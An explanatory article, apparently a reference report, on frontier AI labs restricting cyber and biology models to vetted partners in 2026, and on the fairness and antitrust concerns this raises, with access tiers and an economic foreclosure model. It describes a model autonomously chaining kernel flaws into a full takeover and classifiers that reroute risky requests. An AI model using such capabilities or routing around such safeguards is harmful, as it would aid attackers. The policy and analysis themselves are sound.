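# Fairness and Competition When AI Labs Give Frontier Models Only to Chosen Partners

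## What are limited-access programs for withheld AI models?

In a limited-access program, an AI lab supplies a powerful model, or a less restricted version of a public one, only to parties it has approved. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run the best-known programs. Both build frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability of their time, and used to offer new ones to almost any paying customer once they were ready. In 2026 they began limiting some of their strongest models to selected companies, government agencies and verified professionals.

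The labs limit access because these models are very good at finding flaws in software, and the labs fear that releasing them to everyone without safeguards would help criminals as well as the people who defend computer systems. The objection is that two private companies now decide which security firms, banks and utilities work with the best tools. Axios refers to this power in the title of its article *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

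### How and why a lab withholds a model

A withheld model is a finished model that its developer uses or supplies to some users but does not offer to the general public. Withholding is technically easy because customers normally receive no copy of the model. They send text to servers that the lab controls, where the model runs and returns an answer. The lab can therefore refuse an account, cap its use or close it. It can also place classifiers between the user and the model, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests and either block them or pass them to a weaker model. So a lab can limit who uses the model, or it can let everyone use it and limit who is exempt from the safeguards. Over the course of 2026, the labs moved towards limiting exemptions.

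*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave its name to the general idea of letting people use an AI system at arm's length while the developer controls who uses it, for what, and whether they can modify or copy it. In 2019, OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 by publishing smaller versions first, but Shevlane classed this as selective disclosure because model size is a crude control and users could modify their copies.

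Labs have used such controls most in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers look for flaws in the same way. Some bugs in large programs let an outsider crash a machine or take it over, and a model that reads code well can find them. The code's owner can then write a patch, but an attacker with the same model can write an exploit, a program that uses the bug to break in. The owner may also want an exploit, to prove that the bug is real and that the patch works.

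Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic withheld on these grounds, found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Without human steering, the model combined them into an attack that turned ordinary user access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers have since patched the flaws. Because the wording of a request is a poor guide to the user's purpose, the labs want to know who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a careful owner or from somebody planning a break-in.

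Withholding a model also gives maintainers time to write patches and users time to install them. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic described its partner program as a window in which defenders could fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. This early access may also be worth a lot of money to a partner that sells security products.

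### Three forms of limited access

A hand-picked partner group is the most closed form of limited-access program. The lab chooses which organisations to invite and announces some or all of their names. Outsiders have no published criteria to meet and can only ask to join. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began this way, and Axios reported that organisations spent the following two months lobbying for access.

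Application tiers are more open, because anyone who meets the conditions may apply. The lab publishes tiers that set which models a participant may use and how many requests the safeguards block. For example, OpenAI described three levels of its Trusted Access for Cyber program in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Everybody got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with safeguards that allowed most defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or testing a patch. A smaller set of partners got GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

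A government can also request limited access when the lab wants a general release. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the US government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". By 8 July the White House had cleared a general launch, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

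In practice, programs mix these forms. OpenAI's program has had an invitation-only part from the start. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Anthropic's highest tier, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

### The programs of 2026

OpenAI moved first, launching a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most cyber-capable model to date. The model's safeguards could interfere with legitimate security work, so the pilot gave users who proved their identity a way around them. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive projects.

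Anthropic restricted access much more tightly when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and supplied it to the members of Project Glasswing. The eleven named partners were the big cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip, device and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, the price was to be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). At those rates,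 having the model read ten million tokens of code and write one million tokens of findings would cost $375.

A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI took a different approach and began expanding its program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" for deciding who gets more advanced capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity".

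The contrast was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI also started GPT-5.4-Cyber with a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. On 16 April, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), it listed 17 organisations that had signed up to its program, most of them large banks and established technology or security companies. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also among Anthropic's eleven named partners in Glasswing, which had begun nine days earlier.

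On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, for approved business customers in the United States. The worry is that knowledge useful for designing medicines could also help someone design pathogens. Amgen and Moderna were among the early customers. OpenAI opened the program to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

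On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the program. Many came from industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). By then, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The expanded program still had only about 200 members, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

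A week later Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and offered Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. That is much less reassuring for a security company than for most customers, because its work falls largely in the remaining sessions. Both products cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which brings the $375 job down to $150. Both went offline within days, after the US export directive that Anthropic described in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable was back worldwide by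 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

In August both labs widened access. OpenAI added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its cyber defence project, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a new model for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Anthropic began to offer Mythos 5 indirectly. Business customers could have it scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they could not put questions to the model. Anthropic also began working with security vendors to build Mythos into their products. Such vendors distribute the model as well as use it, and their customers may include firms that could not get direct access.

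In September, OpenAI offered defenders $1 billion in credits, a hundred times the support it offered in February (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*). Anthropic kept the two-product pattern for its next release, offering Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

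On 6 October Anthropic also adopted application tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three, all of which include Mythos models. From least to most permissive, the tiers are Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members, the organisations Anthropic had hand-picked in the spring, were to move into Specialized Access.

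### What competition law covers

A company that a lab turns away may well feel wronged. Whether US antitrust (competition) law can help it depends on a few concepts.

The central statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements between independent parties that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 bans monopolisation, which a single firm can commit. A plaintiff under section 2 must show that the firm has monopoly power in a market and gained or kept it by shutting rivals out, not simply by having a better product. Attempted monopolisation is also illegal if it comes dangerously close to success. Being large or charging high prices is not in itself illegal. A lab that draws up its own customer list acts alone, so a challenge to the list would usually fall under section 2. Section 1 would apply if two labs agreed on whom to exclude, or if a lab and its partners agreed to keep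 out the partners' rivals.

Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. Monopoly power is an extreme degree of market power. To judge either, a court must first define the market. US enforcement agencies often do this by imagining that one firm controls every product in some group and raises the price by about 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow, so the analyst adds the products they would switch to and repeats the test.

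For withheld models, market power depends heavily on how the market is defined. Anthropic looked very strong in April 2026 if the market includes only models that can find and exploit serious flaws unaided, but it was one supplier among many if the market also includes weaker models, older scanning software and human testers. Timing matters too, because courts take little interest in power that competitors are about to erode. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, with only about a third as much output.

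Competition also matters in markets other than the one where labs sell models. Security companies, for example, buy access to models and then compete with each other to protect hospitals, banks and other customers. Foreclosure is conduct that denies rivals an input or customers they need, so that they compete less well. Suppose a lab supplies CrowdStrike but not a smaller competitor, and the competitor's product falls behind because it lacks the model. The competitor has lost an input, and a court would next consider whether customers now face higher prices, worse products or fewer real choices, or whether enough other vendors remain to keep CrowdStrike in check.

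Courts judge agreements under section 1 by one of two tests. Under the per se rule, an agreement is illegal whatever reasons the parties offer. Courts apply this rule to practices that long experience has shown are almost always harmful, such as price-fixing between competitors. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason and weigh harm to competition against benefits. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendant then has to show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most rule-of-reason cases, usually at the first step, so the choice of test often decides the outcome.

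### Unfairness and harm to competition

Much of the criticism of limited access is about fairness to the people left out. The Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), a short comment on GPT-Rosalind, raised the questions of who defines a "legitimate" user and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. A biology institute in Pakistan could not get GPT-Rosalind between April and September, no matter how careful its safety procedures were. But the Sherman Act offers such an institute little help, because harm to one applicant does not by itself amount to harm to competition.

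In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a private antitrust plaintiff must show "antitrust injury", a loss that results from what makes the conduct unlawful. Brunswick, a bowling equipment maker, had taken over bowling centres that could not pay their debts. A rival operator sued, arguing that it would have earned more if the centres had closed. The Court accepted that the rival might have lost money but refused damages because the loss came from continued competition, not from any reduction in it.

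A lab might refuse a ten-person penetration-testing firm's application for an access tier without giving reasons, while admitting a larger rival. The firm may lose contracts, and the lab's decision may be careless or even spiteful. But if dozens of capable testing firms still bid for the same work, customers are no worse off and the firm probably has no antitrust claim. Other law might help the firm in special circumstances, such as when the lab has broken a contract, but no general US rule requires a private seller to treat would-be customers fairly.

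A program can also harm competition while treating every applicant the same. OpenAI offered its "clear, objective criteria" as protection against arbitrary decisions, and clear criteria do help with that. But a lab could publish an admission test, apply it exactly as written, and find that only companies with large security departments pass. If those companies then pulled so far ahead that smaller vendors left the market, customers would be harmed even though no decision broke the published rules.

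## Who is let in, and how is that decided?

Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing itself and published no admission test. By December 2026, both labs were taking applications for most of their restricted models and had published at least some of the conditions. Firms can now read these before applying, and critics can dispute specific conditions. But the labs still have a lot of discretion, and established organisations can meet some of the conditions much more easily than new ones.

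### How Anthropic chose the first partners

In April, Anthropic described its partners only in general terms, as organisations whose core systems made up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface". It did not say how it had judged which software was critical, or whom it had turned down. It invited applications only from open-source maintainers, who look after freely shared code, often without pay.

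Madhavi Singh, who examined the group for the competition-policy site ProMarket, noted that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing. Singh supposed that Anthropic did not consider Meta and Oracle operators of critical internet infrastructure, but found it unclear how that criterion had been set. It fits Oracle's exclusion poorly, because many banks and governments depend on Oracle's databases. Competition may explain OpenAI's absence, since few companies would give their strongest model to a direct competitor, but Google also builds competing models and was included.

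Three of the eleven named partners (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. This overlap is a good reason to ask for the selection criteria, but it is weak evidence of favouritism, because any sensible list of critical software would include theirs. Google, for example, makes a browser and a phone operating system that billions of people use, so a defender would want to check its code early. Outsiders could not assess the other choices in the same way, because Anthropic left most of the group's members unnamed.

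Inviting partners has practical advantages when a lab is in a hurry. Anthropic could brief a few dozen organisations quietly, and many had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. It could also start with widely used software, such as a popular browser, where a fix protects everyone who updates.

Anthropic came closer to stating a criterion in June, when it added about 150 organisations. It wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not specify.

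Counting the people who depend on a piece of software is a sound way to decide what to repair first. It can favour a small volunteer project whose code is used in thousands of other programs. But a commercial supplier that 100 million people rely on is nearly always a large company, so the criterion favours big firms even if nobody intends it to. It also does little for organisations that have to defend themselves but supply nobody else. IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*, written for readers in Australia and New Zealand, suggested that OpenAI's program might be the more realistic route for security professionals there. A firm that Anthropic passed over in April could not find out whether it had failed to meet a requirement, or which one.

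### Anthropic's application tiers

The current version of the Cyber Verification Program, in place since 6 October, is much easier to examine because Anthropic publishes who may apply for each tier, what evidence they need and how long a decision should take.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
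| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models, so a higher tier brings fewer blocked requests rather than a better model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest Mythos model at a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. For many firms, getting access is now probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

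Applicants for Defense Access must prove who they are and describe their security work. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must attest that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its API keys (the passwords that let software call the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys.

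For Red Team Access, Anthropic adds further controls, including company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. The security case for them is strong, because a thief who took over a red-team account would have a model that helps write working exploits. But much of the cost is fixed. A bank with a compliance department may already have all of these controls, while a ten-person firm may have to buy or build several. Still, a firm that asks clients for permission to attack their systems ought to have most of them anyway.

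The caps on users probably serve the same purpose, since a small group is easier to watch. They restrict large organisations much more than small ones. A consultancy with 300 testers can enrol at most a quarter of them, while a firm with ten can enrol all of them.

Anthropic also keeps participants' data to look for misuse, by default for 30 days with Mythos models. This helps it catch approved users who turn to crime, but it can conflict with a security company's promises to its clients. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work.

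Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as flight controls or transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test them and list the work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews the applications with the US government. It warns that operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and steers most operators towards Defense Access.

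Yet existing Glasswing members move into this tier as a group. Anthropic had chosen many of them because they maintain important software, not because their work involves attacking power grids. A water company that joined Glasswing in June therefore goes to the top tier, while a similar company that applies today would probably start at the bottom. It is fair to spare members a sudden loss of access, but this arrangement carries the results of the unpublished selection into the published system.

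If Anthropic turns an applicant down for a higher tier, the applicant keeps any lower tier it qualifies for. It can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Reapplying works much better for a firm that uploaded the wrong certificate than for one that a reviewer distrusted, because Anthropic does not promise to give reasons and names no appeal process, so it also decides the new application. Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

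Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs to act fast when an approved account starts attacking third parties. But a false alarm could cut off a participant that has built its daily work around the model, again with no named appeal process.

### A young testing firm and a bank

Suppose two organisations apply for Red Team Access on the same day, and both have the required security controls. One is a penetration-testing firm that registered eight months ago. It has two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security, a website describing its services and a report from a recent job, but no accreditation. The other is the in-house team of a bank that is certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

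Anthropic asks a testing firm for any one of several proofs in the firm's own name, and the young firm has none of them. The proof can be accreditation from a scheme such as CREST, or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. It can also be authority to assign numbers in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws, or recent credit there for finding a flaw.

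A smaller firm without such proof can still qualify if it meets all four of these conditions. Its business registration must be at least a year old. It must also have public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted work order, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. The young firm meets every condition except the first, so it does not qualify.

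The bank can use its ISO certificate as proof of its security program. It must name the team, its lead and its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. If it counts as critical infrastructure, as large banks usually do, it also needs a listing in a sector registry. To show skill, it can offer certified testers, public research or one redacted internal report. Anthropic sets no minimum age for the team, so the bank could meet the criteria with a month-old team that has no certified testers. Anthropic warns, however, that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

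The one-year rule is based on a company's age, not its size. A two-person firm that registered three years ago can pass, while a startup less than a year old with 50 testers fails unless it has one of the other proofs. Anthropic gives no reason for the rule, but it is probably meant to slow down criminals, who can set up a company in a few days, and to give reviewers a record to check. Age is weak evidence of honesty, however, because a criminal can wait a year or buy an old company. The rule also delays honest new firms that have no other proof.

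Size matters more on the bank's side. A company needs money and staff to get an ISO 27001 certificate. The certificate is evidence that the company protects information carefully, which affects how easily someone could steal its access to the model. It is not evidence that the testers are skilled or honest.

Red Team approval covers only internal use at first, so at this stage the bank and the testing firm are asking to do the same kind of work. The rule that separates them mostly favors established organizations. The firm could be considered a riskier user because it attacks other people's systems, while the bank attacks only its own, and Anthropic has to trust that the owners agreed. That would be a good reason for stricter rules on client work, for which the firm already needs separate permission.

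The young firm has a faster way in than waiting four months. It can apply for Defense Access, look for a flaw in an open-source program and report it to the maintainers. If the CVE entry credits the firm by name, that proof replaces all four conditions. This route rewards skill regardless of a firm's size, but the young firm may have to do unpaid work that the bank is not required to do.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

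OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers above standard access. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, under which some models refuse defensive work less often. OpenAI offers Daybreak Red only to approved business and enterprise organisations, with exceptions for a few individuals. Red reduces refusals on the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires additional approval.

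OpenAI publishes much less than Anthropic about how it decides whom to admit. It evaluates identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Its public guide to Daybreak includes no list of accepted certificates, no review targets and no appeal process. It does say that a purchase or commercial contract alone doesn't guarantee access, which at least limits how far a rich customer can buy its way past the vetting.

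The argument for the ecosystem criterion is reasonable. In May, OpenAI explained that it works with security vendors because they can use what a model finds to protect their customers. For example, a network company can block attacks on its customers while the owners of the flawed software are still preparing a patch. If OpenAI can supervise only so many permissive accounts, it makes sense to start with applicants who will protect many people.

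But a company with ten million customers can nearly always strengthen the ecosystem more than a company with ten thousand, even if both are equally trustworthy. OpenAI's criterion therefore comes closer to favouring size than Anthropic's one-year rule does. Decisions based on it are also hard to dispute, because OpenAI has not said how it measures a company's contribution or how much weight it gives it. A small firm might argue that it finds unusual flaws or serves clinics that large vendors ignore, but it cannot know whether OpenAI would count that.

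This fits poorly with OpenAI's April promise to avoid arbitrary decisions. At the time, OpenAI wanted to automate more of the process so that it would not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Identity checks for Blue come fairly close to that aim, but access to Red depends more on OpenAI's judgement of what an applicant will contribute. Anthropic started with the more closed program, but its published rules are now easier for an applicant to check than OpenAI's.

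### Who can use GPT-Rosalind?

For biology, OpenAI asks about the institution as well as the user. *Request access*, OpenAI's application form for the GPT-Rosalind research preview, lists three principles. The applicant must do legitimate research with "clear public benefit", have strong governance and safety oversight, and control who can use the model. Oversight includes a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. The applicant also goes through a government ID check.

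These conditions address a real danger, since a single malicious employee could misuse a biology model, and an institution that supervises its staff is more likely to notice. Public benefit is harder to judge, especially in early research, when nobody yet knows what the work will lead to. A small laboratory may also be careful in practice without having the written procedures of a drug company.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* divides access into Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for a limited set of organisations. Approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research.

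Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement can apply. Laboratories at US universities also have a separate academic plan, which does not include API access. The institute in Pakistan that had to wait until September cannot use the academic plan, so it needs a commercial agreement first. Eligibility here depends on country and contract, which are weak evidence of how safely a laboratory works. OpenAI may find American universities easier to verify, but it could also verify foreign ones through their governments or funders.

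A rejected applicant can follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact OpenAI support. For organisations that do not need Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted applicants its mainline models for legitimate biological work, with fewer restrictions than ordinary access. Anthropic runs a similar Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Limits on serving customers

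Even after admitting a company to its cyber program, Anthropic requires a separate application for each service or product that uses the model for customers. A company that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the program. The young testing firm would need this approval for nearly all of its paid work, while the bank could start testing its own systems as soon as its access was working.

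Anthropic accepts applications for two kinds of customer-facing use. In a managed service, the applicant's staff operate the model and review the finished work, such as a test report, before giving it to the customer. In a constrained product, customers use software built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. The product must be for defence, with data retention switched on. Anthropic does not yet accept products that customers can prompt, such as a security assistant that answers typed questions. It aims to decide on applications for the two permitted uses in about a week.

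The reason is that a vetted vendor may have unvetted customers. In August, Anthropic argued that the risk is greatest when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it towards harm. A tool that returns only a list of patches is much less useful to an attacker. This argument is convincing for the most dangerous requests, such as writing an exploit, but less so for a product whose customers have all passed the same checks as the vendor. Anthropic's current rules make no exception for such a product.

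OpenAI similarly bars Daybreak members from using their access in customer-facing products. Companies that want to do so must go through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. The program offers product integrations with limited workflows, and managed services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model. Companies first fill in OpenAI's form, *Become a Daybreak partner*, describing the customer need, the proposed use and the capabilities they hope to build. OpenAI then decides whether they fit, without promising admission or a timetable.

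These limits matter more to security vendors than to almost anyone else, because vendors make their money by protecting other people's systems, while a bank gets most of the benefit of a model by using it on its own. The permitted forms also favor vendors with large staffs. A managed service needs people to operate the model and review the results, so a company with a thousand consultants can sell far more of it than a company with ten. A small software company would usually prefer to sell a product that customers run themselves, but such products face the tightest restrictions.

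Vendors already use admission as a selling point. In Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*, Roi Karo of the security company Check Point called the company "one of a select group of security vendors" in OpenAI's partner program and "uniquely positioned" to bring frontier AI to customers. A rival still waiting for an answer cannot make that claim, even if its product is just as good.

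Vendors also have to describe their planned products to a lab that may sell something similar and can refuse approval. Both Anthropic and OpenAI need to know what a product does before they can judge whether it is safe. But Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code with Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI sells its own tools for scanning code and preparing patches.

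## Can selective access entrench the firms that receive it?

Selective access can entrench the firms that receive it, at least for a while. A lab can favour its own products over those of companies that depend on its models, and it can favour some customers over others. Whether either advantage lasts depends mostly on how soon outsiders can get a comparable model. In 2026 that took from a few weeks to six months, depending on the work they wanted to do and how much of it the safeguards blocked. Partners gained a lot during that time, and a competitor that gets the model later may not win back the customers it has lost.

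### Why a lab might supply its rivals badly

Suppose a lab sells its model to security vendors and also sells its own code scanner. It earns $4 in model fees for each customer a vendor serves and $10 for each customer it serves itself. If the lab gives a vendor a worse model and the vendor loses 100 customers, the lab loses $400 in fees. It gains overall only if more than 40 of those customers switch to its own scanner. If only 25 switch, the lab is $150 worse off.

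*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) traces the theory behind this example to Salop and Scheffman, who showed in the 1980s that a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, without having to sell at a loss to drive them out.

The classic reply is that a supplier usually earns more by selling to everyone. If the vendor serves customers better than the lab does, it might earn $12 per customer before paying for the model. The lab could then raise its fee to $11 and earn more from the vendor's customers than by serving them itself, so it would have no reason to drive the vendor away.

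This reply works only if the lab can charge each buyer what access is worth to them. Labs mostly publish one price per token, and a price that suits the maker of a homework app may leave a security vendor with a large profit. The lab can capture that profit only by taking the vendor's customers. It may also fear that a successful vendor will train a competing model.

The reply is weaker still when customers cannot easily leave. In one version of Besanson's model, a lab treats developers well while they are deciding whether to build on its technology. Once switching has become expensive, the lab lowers the quality of their service to just above the level at which they would leave. Project Glasswing went in the opposite order, starting closed and opening up later, so it delayed outsiders but did not trap them. Lock-in is a greater danger for the vendors that have since built Mythos into their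 products.

### When does discrimination pay?

Besanson's basic model has one supplier, which runs an AI model and sells an app built on it. Rivals pay for access to the same AI model and sell competing apps. The supplier decides how well the AI model works for each rival, for example by giving some slower answers or fewer features. Better service costs more to provide. It also draws rivals into the market, which brings in access fees but takes customers from the supplier's own app.

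According to equation 8 of the paper, the supplier gives rivals worse service than its own app if, and only if:

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the supplier gains by widening the quality gap between its own app and the others. The right side is what it loses in access fees because worse service keeps rivals away. The table defines each symbol and gives made-up example values.

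| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | Share of an app's quality that comes from the AI model | 0.6 |
| m | Supplier's profit margin on its own app | 0.5 |
| S | Market share of the supplier's app | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| ρ (rho) | Probability that a rival enters the market | 0.8 |
| η (eta) | Elasticity of entry: how strongly entry responds to quality | 0.5 |
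| p | Price of access | 0.05 or 0.15 |
| q | Quality of service a rival receives, from 0 to 1 | To be calculated |

In this example, gamma, which sets how quickly better service becomes expensive, is 0.1. Phi, an extra cost for serving rivals better than oneself, is 0. Market shares and the probability of entry stay fixed throughout.

The supplier improves its own service until further improvement would cost more than it brings in, which happens at a quality of 0.63 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1). It improves a rival's service only until the extra access fees no longer cover both the cost of the improvement and the profit that its own app loses. At an access price of 0.05, that happens at a quality of 0.40. The left side of the condition is then 0.072 and the right side is about 0.049, so the supplier discriminates.

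At an access price of 0.15, the rival's figure rises to 0.73. The right side is then about 0.082, which is more than 0.072, so the supplier no longer has a motive to discriminate. The motive disappears once the access price reaches about 0.11. Taken literally, the model implies that at 0.15 the supplier would serve rivals better than its own app, but a lab that runs both on the same servers would more likely treat them alike.

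A high price can protect a lab's rivals, because it makes each of them more valuable to the lab as a customer. Anthropic has cut the price of its best Mythos model by about two thirds since April. The cut helps security vendors, but it may also leave Anthropic with less to lose if one of them fails. That loss depends on Anthropic's profit from each vendor, which may have held up if the model also became cheaper to run.

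Competition between labs has the same effect as a high price. Rivals that can easily switch labs respond strongly to bad service, which means a higher elasticity. Price and elasticity enter the calculation only multiplied together, so tripling the elasticity to 1.5 removes the motive just as tripling the price does. Besanson's model has a single supplier and represents the threat of switching only through the elasticity, so it fits best where a product depends heavily on one lab's model.

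The model probably also understates what a lab loses by weakening a vendor, because each rival in the model pays a fixed fee however much it sells. Real labs charge by the token, so a vendor that loses half its customers buys fewer tokens and the lab earns less from it.

Besanson applied the model to real companies and got a service gap of 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and only 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. These numbers are illustrations, since several of the inputs are judgements that public data can't settle. A plausible reason for Anthropic's low figure is that about 80% of its revenue came from businesses and developers, so it had a lot to lose by serving them badly. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its coding tool, Claude Code, over competitors such as Cursor and Windsurf that use its models.

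### Adding a withheld model

In a limited-access program, outsiders get a different model, not just slower service. Besanson describes this with two numbers. The tier gap, τ (tau), is the difference in capability between a lab's withheld model and its best public one, as a fraction of the withheld model's capability. If the withheld model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 60, τ is 0.25. Partner exclusivity, κ (kappa), is the fraction of the lab's paying customers who cannot use the withheld model. If 50 customers out of 1,000 have access, κ is 0.95.

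According to Proposition 5 of the paper, the lab gains more from foreclosure as τ rises, as long as some customers are excluded, and as κ rises, as long as the withheld model is better. For cybersecurity in April 2026, Besanson put κ at 0.95 and τ between 0.25 and 0.40, basing the τ range on a comparison of Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.7.

The value for κ does not fit its definition. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so programs with 50 and 200 members each excluded over 99.9% of them. Most of those customers do not compete with any partner. A more useful measure would be how many firms in one line of business, such as penetration testing, had access and how many did not.

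The proof also omits the classic objection that the lab loses the fees an excluded rival would have paid for the withheld model. Besanson counts the customers who move to the lab's own product when the rival loses access, but not those lost fees, which could be large at Mythos Preview's prices. Proposition 5 therefore gives a good reason to think that exclusion weakens rivals, but it does not establish that the lab profits overall.

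The proposition is about the lab's gain, but the same equations give a rough estimate of a partner's. If two vendors each receive the quality of 0.40 from the example, and one also gets a withheld model with a τ of 0.3, that partner sells about 7% more than the outsider, provided their prices and their own efforts stay equal. The exact figure depends on how the equations scale quality, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. But the partner gains even if the lab sells no competing product, so a lab could entrench some of its customers without meaning to.

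Besanson argues that these gains last for as long as the lab chooses to withhold the model. That is true only if nobody else offers a comparable one. τ compares two models from the same lab, so it could stay at 0.3 even after every excluded vendor had bought an equally good model from another lab. An excluded vendor's disadvantage depends on the gap between the partner's model and the best one the vendor can get from anyone.

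### What the partners gained

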